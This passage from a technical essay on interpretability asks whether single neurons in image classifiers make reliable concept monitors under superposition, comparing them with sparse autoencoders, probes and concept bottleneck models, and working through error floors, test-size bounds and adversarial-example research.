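| Bright round spots | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A cat with whiskers, fur and bright eyes gives the original neuron a value of 1.8, as does a car with a windscreen and headlights. The cat subunit has a value of 1.6 for the cat and 0.2 for the car, so a threshold of 1 separates them. The remaining 0.2 comes from the shared input.

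Subunits can be negative, so monitoring them could also catch some detections that the original neuron misses. If the cat subunit reads 2 and the car subunit reads −2, the original neuron reads 0, but a monitor on the cat subunit would still raise an alarm.

The subunits always add up to the original neuron, so the rest of the network receives exactly the same value as before. In a test on DINOv2, classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while some competing methods lost up to seven percentage points.

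The method currently works only for certain types of layer, and only if the layer below keeps the concepts apart. It also treats each neuron separately, so several neurons may each have a cat subunit. A monitor on one of them could still miss cats that activate only the others.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts in the whole layer at once. In the basic version, an encoder turns the layer's activations z into a longer list of features f, and a decoder tries to reconstruct z from them:

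f = ReLU(W_enc(z − b)), z′ = W_dec f + b.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the features, which pushes most features to zero for any given image. Some newer versions instead limit how many features can be active. Each feature is a weighted combination of neurons and can serve as a detector. Training needs no concept labels, but someone must then work out what each feature responds to, usually by looking at images that activate it.

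*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used autoencoders to separate several of the network's mixed neurons. One neuron, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Another, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Increasing the sparsity penalty weakened the third feature and strengthened the other two, so the remaining mixture seems to depend partly on a training setting. The paper presents these cases as examples, without a systematic test, and covers only the first five layers. Unit 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, is in a later layer.

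*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) introduces a score for how similar a feature's images are and applies it to CLIP. DINOv2 turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score averages the cosine similarity between the lists for each pair of images, giving more weight to pairs that activate the feature strongly. The best score among CLIP's original neurons was 0.01 in every layer tested. The best score for an autoencoder with no more features than the layer had neurons was 0.57 to 0.86 in most cases, and an autoencoder with 64 times as many reached 1.00.

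In one study, 71 participants compared the 16 top images of one neuron with those of another and chose the more coherent set. Their choices matched the score 79% of the time overall, 56% when the two neurons' scores were within 0.1 of each other, and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The score of 0.01 probably understates how well the original neurons would work as monitors. The calculation rescales each neuron's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a neuron ranges from −10 to 10, an ordinary image with an activation of 0 gets a weight of 0.5. Pairs of ordinary images then dominate the average because there are so many of them, even if the strongest activations all come from one concept. An autoencoder feature is exactly zero for most images, so those images don't affect its score.

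Bağcı and colleagues compared their subunits with several autoencoders on DINOv2, using eight times as many features as neurons. In the table, coherence measures how similar the top images are. The last column uses Oikarinen and Weng's test to measure how well a single label predicts activations across the whole image set.

| Representation | Classification accuracy | Share of variation reproduced | Coherence | Prediction from label |
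|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 84.3% | 100% | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 77.6% | 47.8% | 19.3 | 10.8 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 82.1% | 88.7% | 52.1 | 30.2 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 82.9% | 90.3% | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| DUNE subunits | 84.3% | 100% | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The drop in accuracy occurs when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A monitor doesn't need to replace them, because it can run beside the network without changing the network's predictions. But if the autoencoder leaves out 11% of the variation, the monitor could still miss a rare concept that is in that part and has no feature.

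Retraining an autoencoder can also change its features. Features from repeated runs of the Archetypal autoencoder, a version designed for stability, had an average similarity of 87%, compared with 92% for the subunits. An operator would therefore have to recheck the labels and thresholds after retraining.

### Mixing that remains in the features

Some features remain polysemantic. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) show two examples in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The top images for one include animals, textures, boats and food, while the other combines islands with musical instruments. Both scored about 0.3 on the measure used by Pach and colleagues.

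That measure also depends on the model used to compare the images. In CLIP, even unrelated images tend to have similar lists of numbers, with an average cosine of 0.52, compared with 0.07 in DINOv3. The same features therefore look purer with CLIP than with DINOv3. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2, and the very low scores of their original neurons suggest that it had little of this bias.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a measure that needs no outside model. They treat two images as similar if the autoencoder describes them with many of the same features:

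similarity = (features active in both) / (features active in either).

A feature's score is the average similarity of the images that activate it. The feature that activates for animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05. However, this measure assumes that images with the same concept also share other features. A good detector for red objects might activate for fire engines, roses and post boxes, and would score low because they have little else in common.

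Visual features may be harder to separate than linguistic ones. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained one autoencoder on both image patches and words from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text. In layer 15, the average monosemanticity score was 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language. Some of this gap may come from the measurement, because image similarity and text similarity are not on a common scale.

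Liao and colleagues also compared the patches that activate a feature with the region an object occupies. One feature associated with a park bench also responded to the grass. Even when they chose the best-matching feature for each region, the average intersection over union was only 0.516. If the two areas are equal in size, about a third of each lies outside the other. Adding a penalty that encourages neighbouring, related patches to activate the same features raised the overlap to 0.594. Activity on the surrounding grass may not matter for a monitor that only has to detect a bench somewhere in the picture, but the monitor will raise a false alarm if grass activates the feature when there is no bench.

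The layer itself sometimes loses information, as in the pentagon example. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three concepts in two neurons. The first concept has its own neuron, and the other two share the second neuron with opposite signs. When the concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the neurons' activations are 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. With a threshold of 0.4, it detects the weakest concept and misses the other two.

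Cui and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the autoencoder recovers the original concepts when those concepts are so rare that they almost never occur together. Otherwise, it generally cannot recover them fully.

### A cleaner feature is not yet a tested detector

Coherence scores, like checks of top-activating images, don't show how many relevant images a feature misses. If a collection contained 1,000 pictures of koalas and a feature responded only to ten nearly identical close-ups, its score would be almost perfect, but it would detect only 1% of the koalas. The largest autoencoders' scores of 1.00 could come from features like this, since a score that high requires the images to have almost identical descriptions in DINOv2.

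A high score doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate either. The score gives strong activations more weight, while a monitor counts every image above its threshold equally. Weak activations from many unrelated images can therefore cause most of the alarms while lowering the score only a little. Testing a feature as a monitor requires fixing a threshold and counting hits and false alarms on labelled images, as it does for a neuron. Pach and colleagues evaluate their features by coherence and by their effect on a language model's descriptions of images, and neither test provides these counts.

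### Evidence in favour of neurons

Autoencoders may also look better than neurons partly because researchers compare them with neurons from the wrong part of the network. In a transformer, each layer expands its input into a long list of activations, applies a non-linearity to each one and then compresses them into an output. As in a convolutional layer, applying the non-linearity separately encourages concepts to align with individual neurons in the expanded list. This doesn't apply to the compressed output, or to the running total to which each layer adds its output. The CLIP neurons in the comparison by Pach and colleagues came from that running total and from the model's final output.

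In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice matters in Llama 3.1. They looked for small sets of neurons that let the model choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents", with all other neurons held at their average values. Sets drawn from the expanded activations could be about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from the compressed outputs. With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce almost all of the behaviour. That set was about as small as one made of autoencoder features, and it avoided the extra training and reconstruction error. Llama 3.1 is a language model, so the result may not carry over to vision.

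These results weaken the case for replacing neurons with autoencoder features, but they don't support relying on a single neuron. The best sets contained about 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues also measured how much the neurons influenced the model's output, and a neuron can influence the choice of verb while still producing many false positives as a detector of plural nouns.

### Training the network to report concepts

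One can also train a network to detect the required concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first gives each concept a score, then uses only those scores to choose a category. Training minimises

(error on the category) + λ · (error on the concepts).

Each concept score is the output of one neuron, but training has fixed its label and adjusted the earlier layers to support it.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models on photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 attributes such as a black wing or grey legs. The concept detectors had an average balanced accuracy of 91%, with none below 60%, and agreed with the labels in 95.7% of cases. If each attribute had appeared in a fifth of the images, these averages would correspond to a hit rate of about 83% and a false-positive rate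 of about 1.2%, so about 95% of alarms would be correct. For an attribute present in only 0.2% of images, the same rates would mean that about 12% of alarms were correct.

This performance required about 537,000 labels, covering 112 attributes for each of 4,794 training images. The detectors can also disagree on individual images. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five separately trained models gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that the bird had grey legs. An operator using only one of these models would not see the disagreement.

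The labels mean little if training gives the concept error too little weight. In a test with simple coloured shapes, the outputs of a model trained with λ = 1 matched the concept labels 98.5% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the match fell to 51.6%, although the model still put 99.6% of the images in the right category. Each image had four of the ten concepts, so a detector that always output "absent" would have matched 60% of the labels. The model's concept scores carried other information about the category.

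To discourage this, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one set of concept detectors with five classifiers at once, each of which had to work without some of the concept scores. At λ = 0.1, this raised agreement with the labels from 56.6% to 62.3%, which is only slightly better than always answering "absent". Increasing the weight on the labels helped much more than adding classifiers.

### Monitoring statistics from whole layers

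A monitor can also summarise whole layers without labelling any neuron. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one for a system that detects road users from laser distance measurements. The monitor predicts whether the system has missed at least one road user, which is a different task from detecting a named concept in a photograph. For every channel in the chosen layers, it records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activation map. A small network, trained on examples labelled by whether the system had missed something, uses these statistics from several moments in time to make the prediction.

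The best version used 384 channels from two layers and a sequence of four moments. It ranked a random moment with a miss above a random moment without one 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a version that used only the current moment. The trained network adds 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to calculate the summaries.

These rankings produce many false alarms. The test set had 6,019 moments, 918 of them with a missed road user. At a threshold that caught 95% of the misses, the false-positive rate was 75.9%, which means about 872 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. Precision was 18%, compared with 15% for raising an alarm every time. At a threshold that caught half of the misses, precision was about 27%. Reading hundreds of channels therefore doesn't guarantee a good monitor. This task is especially hard because the activations come from the same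 system that failed to detect the road user.

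## Whether superposition makes single-neuron monitoring unsafe in principle

Every detector described so far makes errors, whether it uses one neuron or hundreds. For single neurons, one can argue that better labels and thresholds will never reduce the errors enough to make monitoring safe, because superposition itself causes them. The strongest form of this argument has five premises.

1. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons.
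2. So at least some neurons carry several concepts.
3. A monitor that sees one number cannot tell which concept produced it.
4. No inspection of finite data can show that a given neuron is free of a second concept.
5. The rare or hostile images that matter most for safety are the ones on which interference is worst.
6. Therefore nobody can rely on a single-neuron monitor for safety.

Some of these premises hold only in a weaker form than the conclusion needs.

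### More concepts than neurons

Superposition certainly exists in some networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a language model, cites the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues as showing that it "definitely occurs in at least some situations". The extent of superposition in a full-sized image classifier is harder to establish.

The simplest evidence comes from the last layer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet scores from a layer of 512 neurons. The directions for the categories therefore cannot all be perpendicular. This argument doesn't apply to InceptionV1, whose last hidden layer has 1,024 neurons. Even in ResNet-18, the categories may not be separate concepts, because a network could compute the scores for dozens of dog breeds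 from a smaller number of properties, such as coat length and ear shape.

Earlier layers have no list of categories to count. According to Shi and colleagues, activations alone can't show whether these layers use superposition, because the answer depends on which concepts are on the list, how accurately they must be recovered and what kind of read-out is allowed. Some networks may not use superposition at all. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found no sign of it in small transformers that sort or reverse sequences, probably because these tasks use the same concepts on nearly every input. Photographs are more varied, so this result may not apply to image models.

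Categories may also have to share dimensions in a layer that has plenty of neurons. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 neurons in the last layer to recognise only ten categories. Training commonly includes a penalty on large weights. When this penalty was strong, as few as six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the layer's activations, so the ten categories had to share about six dimensions.

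Whether a layer is in superposition matters mainly for monitors that use weighted sums of neurons, because these sums can separate perpendicular concepts without error. It matters less for a single-neuron monitor, since a neuron such as unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars either way.

### One mixed neuron or many

Premise 2 follows from premise 1. If each neuron had a weight for at most one concept, and each concept needed at least one neuron, a layer of 832 neurons could hold at most 832 concepts. With more concepts than that, at least one neuron must have weights for two or more.

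But that neuron may be one of very few mixed ones. Suppose 830 of the 832 neurons each hold one concept and the other two hold five concepts between them, arranged as in the pentagon example. The layer then stores 835 concepts, and an operator who monitored one of the 830 pure neurons would face no interference. Storing thousands of concepts would require far more sharing, but the theory still doesn't fix the proportion of mixed neurons, and the toy networks often contained both pure and mixed neurons.

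Most of the neurons that Goh and colleagues and Mu and Andreas inspected seemed coherent. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small automated test of synthesised images for 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse-autoencoder features. It concludes that a neuron does not always have one stable meaning and presents this as suggestive of superposition. Premise 2 claims no more than that neurons do not always have one meaning, which leaves open whether a particular neuron is mixed.

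An operator can't assume that an important concept will get a neuron that responds only to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, suggests that rare concepts are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But ordinary training doesn't account for which concepts an operator considers critical, so a critical concept that is rare in the training images may still share its neurons unless someone adds that concept to the training objective.

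### The error floor

Premise 3 is too strong. A monitor only needs to show whether the labelled concept is present, and one number can do that if no image with the concept produces the same reading as an image without it.

Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 6 and 10 for cats, between 1 and 5 for cars, and close to zero for everything else. The neuron is polysemantic, but a threshold of 5.5 catches every cat and raises no false alarms. Now suppose the range for cars is 4 to 8 instead, and every value within each range is equally likely.

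| Threshold | Cats missed | Cars that raise an alarm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other, but the sum never falls below 50%. This is the neuron's error floor for telling cats from cars. In general,

lowest possible (miss rate + false-positive rate) = 1 − (largest difference between hit rate and false-positive rate at any threshold).

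Gale and colleagues measured each neuron's maximum informedness, which is the largest difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates at any threshold. Subtracting this score from 1 gives the lowest possible sum of the neuron's false-negative and false-positive rates. That minimum is about 9% for their best Monarch butterfly neuron, which scored 0.91, and about 18% for fc6.1199, which scored 0.82.

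A more elaborate rule, such as accepting only readings within a certain band, can sometimes do better than a threshold. Even the best rule has a floor, which equals the area that the two distributions of readings share:

floor = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₀(x)) dx,

where p₁ and p₀ are the distributions with and without the concept. In the example, both have a height of ¼ between 6 and 8, which gives 2 × ¼ = 50% again.

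Real readings rarely have sharp limits, so the next table uses bell curves of equal width for both distributions, with the threshold halfway between their averages. The last column gives the precision if one image in 1,000 contains the concept.

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4% |
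| 6 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 43% |
| 8 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 97% |

The minimum error rate never reaches zero, because the tails of two normal distributions always overlap, but it hardly matters when their means are eight standard deviations apart. At four standard deviations, the error rates look small, but 96% of the alarms are false because the monitored feature is rare.

So premise 3 holds when a neuron's readings overlap, but not when they are well separated, as with the Trump neuron at its highest activations. Adding neurons to the monitor can lower the floor but can't raise it, since an ideal rule can ignore the extra readings. It may not remove the floor entirely, though. In the pentagon example, two concepts together produced exactly the same activations on both neurons as a third concept alone.

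### What a test without errors can establish

Taken literally, premise 4 is true. If a second trigger appeared in one image in a million, a random sample of 3,000 images would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. Examining the weights can reveal triggers that no sample contains, as it might have done for the curve detectors. But proving that a neuron responds only to cats would require a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a cat, which nobody has.

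An operator can still put an upper limit on how often the neuron errs. If the false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent images without the concept is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Images tested, with no false alarms | Upper limit on false-positive rate | False alarms this allows per million images |
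|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The size of the test needed depends on what the monitor is for. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains the concept, the hit rate is 90%, and the operator wants at least half of the alarms to be correct. The false-positive rate must then be below 0.009%, and showing this takes about 33,000 images without a false alarm. A computer can process that many quickly, but someone has to make sure that none of them contains the concept.

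An upper limit on the neuron's miss rate is harder to establish, because it requires images that contain the concept. If an operator finds 60 pictures of a rare object and the neuron detects the object in all of them, the operator can conclude only that it misses fewer than about 5% of such pictures.

These limits hold only if the operator chooses the neuron, the label and the threshold before looking at the test images. Someone who searches 5,000 neurons for one without errors will find some that were merely lucky. Allowing for this raises the limit from about 3/n to about 11.5/n, so the test needs nearly four times as many images for the same limit. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves a related result about labels. If the list of candidate concepts is finite and the images are a random sample, the label that fits a neuron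 best on the sample will fit new images nearly as well as any other label on the list, within a margin that depends partly on the length of the list. However, the best label may still be a poor one, and the result does not rule out that the neuron also responds to a second concept.

The other condition is that the test images are drawn independently from the same mix as the images the monitor will receive. Successive frames from one video are far from independent. If the mix changes but no type of image becomes more than r times as common as it was in the test, the false-positive rate grows by at most a factor of r, so a limit of 0.1% becomes 1% when r is 10. The test gives no limit for types of image it did not include. This is why the hypothetical cat monitor failed when it moved from a setting without cars to a busy street.

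Premise 4 therefore rules out proving that a neuron is pure, but a monitor can have an acceptable error rate without a pure neuron. The operator instead needs some assurance that the images won't change much, but premise 5 is a reason to doubt that.

### Rare images and crowded images

Premise 5 makes separate claims about rare and hostile images. The claim about rare images has some theoretical support. In the toy networks, training left some interference between concepts that seldom appeared together, so an unusual combination, such as a dog on the bonnet of a car, could produce errors that ordinary photographs do not.

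The amount of interference in an image depends on how many other concepts are active and how strongly each affects the neuron, so a rare image doesn't necessarily have a lot of it. A picture of a pangolin on a white background may be rare, but it contains far less that could interfere with a pangolin detector than a common street scene does. The monitor might still miss the pangolin because the network never learned to recognise pangolins, but superposition would not have caused that failure.

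### Hostile images

More evidence supports the claim about hostile images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Superposition may explain why such small changes work.

On ordinary images, positive and negative interference mostly cancel, but an attacker can look for a change to the image whose contributions all have the same sign. Suppose 200 concepts each overlap the monitored direction by 0.035, which is typical for random directions in a layer of 832 neurons, and each is active at a tenth of its full strength. The total interference is typically about 0.05 if the signs are random, but it reaches 200 × 0.1 × 0.035 = 0.7 if they all match, which is enough to cross a threshold of 0.5.

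*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using toy networks that represent 100 concepts with 20 neurons. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which the concepts ranged from always present to present a tenth of the time. Rarer concepts led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. For one kind of attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Training networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. The average overlap between concepts in the ordinary network they examined was about twice that in its resistant counterpart.

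Gorton and Lewis then used sparse autoencoders to estimate superposition in ResNet18. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Under a strong attack, the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage rose from 126 to 351, while a simpler attack barely changed it. The rise is consistent with the idea that attacks activate many interfering concepts, but the autoencoders might also describe altered images poorly for some other reason. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that they can't change superposition in a real network to observe the effect. They consider superposition a major factor but can't say how much it contributes.

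Stevinson and colleagues had more control over the amount of superposition. In their synthetic task, a network had to name the category with the most evidence in its input, so they could check that an alteration had not changed the correct answer. An attack program found alterations that matched those predicted from the overlaps between categories, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they kept one category perpendicular to the rest, attacks on the other categories did not change its inputs.

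They then trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the category scores. An attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". Across successful attacks, the overlaps between category directions predicted these side effects well when the layer was narrow and less well when it was wide. With ten categories, the average correlation between the overlaps and the side effects was 0.89 for a layer of two neurons and 0.16 for a layer of ten.

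This shows that the side effects follow the overlaps, but not that the overlaps made the attacks possible. Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the layer narrowed, so something other than crowding in that layer must also have made them vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say that their experiments show superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They also mainly studied the final category scores instead of the neurons in earlier layers.

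Bereska and colleagues report evidence that complicates the picture. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and estimated the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks might be expected to reduce F. In ResNet-18, this training cut F by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The increase in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. In simpler networks, F tended to rise when the task was easy and neurons were plentiful, and to fall when the task was harder or the network very narrow.

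So a network can become harder to attack while representing more features. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but F measures only how many features are in use, not how much their directions overlap. A network could add features while arranging them to overlap less. Bereska and colleagues also caution that the numbers depend on the quality of the autoencoder and are useful only for comparing networks measured in the same way.

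### Ordinary-looking images that mislead

An attacker can mislead an image classifier without altering pixels. Gandelsman and colleagues did this to a transformer version of CLIP with generated pictures that contain unusual combinations of things. They had first examined the second-order effects of CLIP's neurons, meaning each neuron's influence on the final output through later attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. Silencing a neuron reveals little of this influence, because other neurons often carry the same information and compensate.

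Each neuron had a significant effect on the output for fewer than 2% of images. On those images, it pushed the output in roughly one direction, which the researchers could describe with a short list of texts. One neuron's list included a stretch limousine, a motorhome and a yacht, so a monitor that uses that neuron to detect cars might also raise an alarm for a yacht.

The researchers then used such accidental links to make pictures that CLIP would put in the wrong one of two categories. For each of five pairs of categories, they generated 100 pictures and repeated the experiment three times. On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 of the 100 pictures for dogs and deer and between 5.3 and 8.0 for the other four pairs. When they instead used random neurons to choose what the pictures contained, the average was at most 1.3.

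The difference shows that knowing the neurons' other concepts helps an attacker, although at least three quarters of the pictures still failed to mislead CLIP. The attack drew on 100 neurons at once and targeted the final classification, so these figures are not error rates for a single-neuron monitor. Gandelsman and colleagues did not study how neurons affect one another, and they note that one neuron's activity could suppress another's and weaken the attack. Their image generator also sometimes left out important parts of the description.

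None of these studies tested an attack on a single-neuron monitor, so the size of the risk is unknown. An attacker may be able to cause a false alarm just by showing the classifier a picture of the neuron's other concept. Causing a miss is harder, because the attacker has to lower the neuron's activation without hiding the monitored object. This part of the argument doesn't apply to a wildlife camera, which has no opponent who would try either.

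### What the monitor is for

The argument against relying on such a monitor is strongest when an inactive neuron is treated as proof that a concept is absent. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images, and the monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. When the neuron is inactive, the chance that the concept is present falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This is useful evidence, but the monitor would still miss about 1,000 cases in a million images. If someone is trying to hide the concept, the 90% hit rate may not hold.

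An alarm that sends images to a human reviewer has to meet a lower standard. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show something a platform wants to find. A single-neuron monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.9% would send the reviewer 989 images, 90 of which are targets. A random sample of 989 images would contain about one target. The reviewer therefore finds about 90 times as many targets for the same number of images, even though 91% of the alarms are false. Interference reduces this benefit but doesn't cancel it, provided the platform doesn't treat unflagged images as safe and the false alarms don't fall mainly on one group of people.

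Errors matter even less in exploratory auditing, which doesn't require a neuron to respond to only one concept. An auditor looking for problems in a network wants to know what else activates a neuron, so an unexpected response can be the finding. Goh and colleagues found the link between terrorism and Islam in CLIP this way. Gandelsman and colleagues likewise suggest that defenders could use their method to discover confusions before an attacker does and then train the network to avoid them.

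### The same argument against probes and autoencoders

If the argument ruled out every use of a single neuron, it would also rule out the usual replacements. A linear probe also picks up interference from every active concept whose direction overlaps its weights. Finite data can't prove that a probe responds to only one concept, and an attacker can try to exploit its overlaps too. The same is true of the classifier's own category scores, which Stevinson and colleagues attacked.

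A probe differs from a neuron in the amount of interference, because training can adjust the probe's weights to reduce it. The case for preferring probes therefore depends on measured error floors, not on superposition alone.

Sparse autoencoders have a further advantage, because their encoder can set weak interference to exactly zero. But some of their features remain mixed, and a general feature can fail to activate when a more specific one takes over. No published comparison in vision measures hit rates and false alarms for all three kinds of monitor. For language models, Shi and colleagues describe a test by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts named in advance, in which simple supervised methods, including linear probes, detected the concepts better than autoencoder features did. Kantamneni and colleagues tried conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as scarce or mislabelled training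 data. Probes built on autoencoder features did better than ordinary probes on some datasets but worse on average. Autoencoders can also suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, an advantage these tests did not measure.

### Guarantees or layers of imperfect monitors

Researchers disagree about how much safety work can proceed before anyone resolves superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues take the more demanding view. They want to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and they consider a complete list of its features a promising way to support such claims. Nobody can read that list off the neurons while the features are in superposition. The paper is mainly about language models, but its reasoning applies to any claim that a network lacks a certain kind of detector or mechanism.

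Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) share part of this concern in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that also deals mostly with language models. They warn that a safety guarantee based on an incomplete understanding of the model can fail unexpectedly, and they list false confidence among the risks of interpretability. But they treat interpretability as one method among several, to be combined with behavioural tests. They contrast an "ambitious" programme, which aims at complete understanding, with a "pragmatic" one, which judges methods by how well they perform on practical safety tasks.

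The pragmatic view is more reasonable for most image monitors, because an operator can measure a monitor's errors without a full list of the network's concepts. The demanding view is right about claims that something never happens, because no error rate can support them.

Combining imperfect monitors helps only if they fail on different images. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of cases, and an alarm from either one is enough. If their misses are independent, only 1% of cases escape both, but if they miss the same images, the second monitor catches nothing new. Either way, the pair can raise up to twice as many false alarms as one monitor.

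Results from Stevinson and colleagues suggest that two similar networks may not fail independently under attack. In their synthetic task, they tested attacks designed for one network on another that had started from different random weights. Only 5% of the attacks carried over when the training inputs were uncorrelated, but 98% did when correlations in the data pushed both networks towards the same arrangement of concepts. Their vision transformers also developed similar overlaps from different starting points, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. An operator who trains a second copy of the network on the same photographs and monitors the matching neuron may therefore gain little protection against a deliberate attack. A check that doesn't use the network, such as a person looking at a random sample of unflagged images, is less likely to miss the same images.
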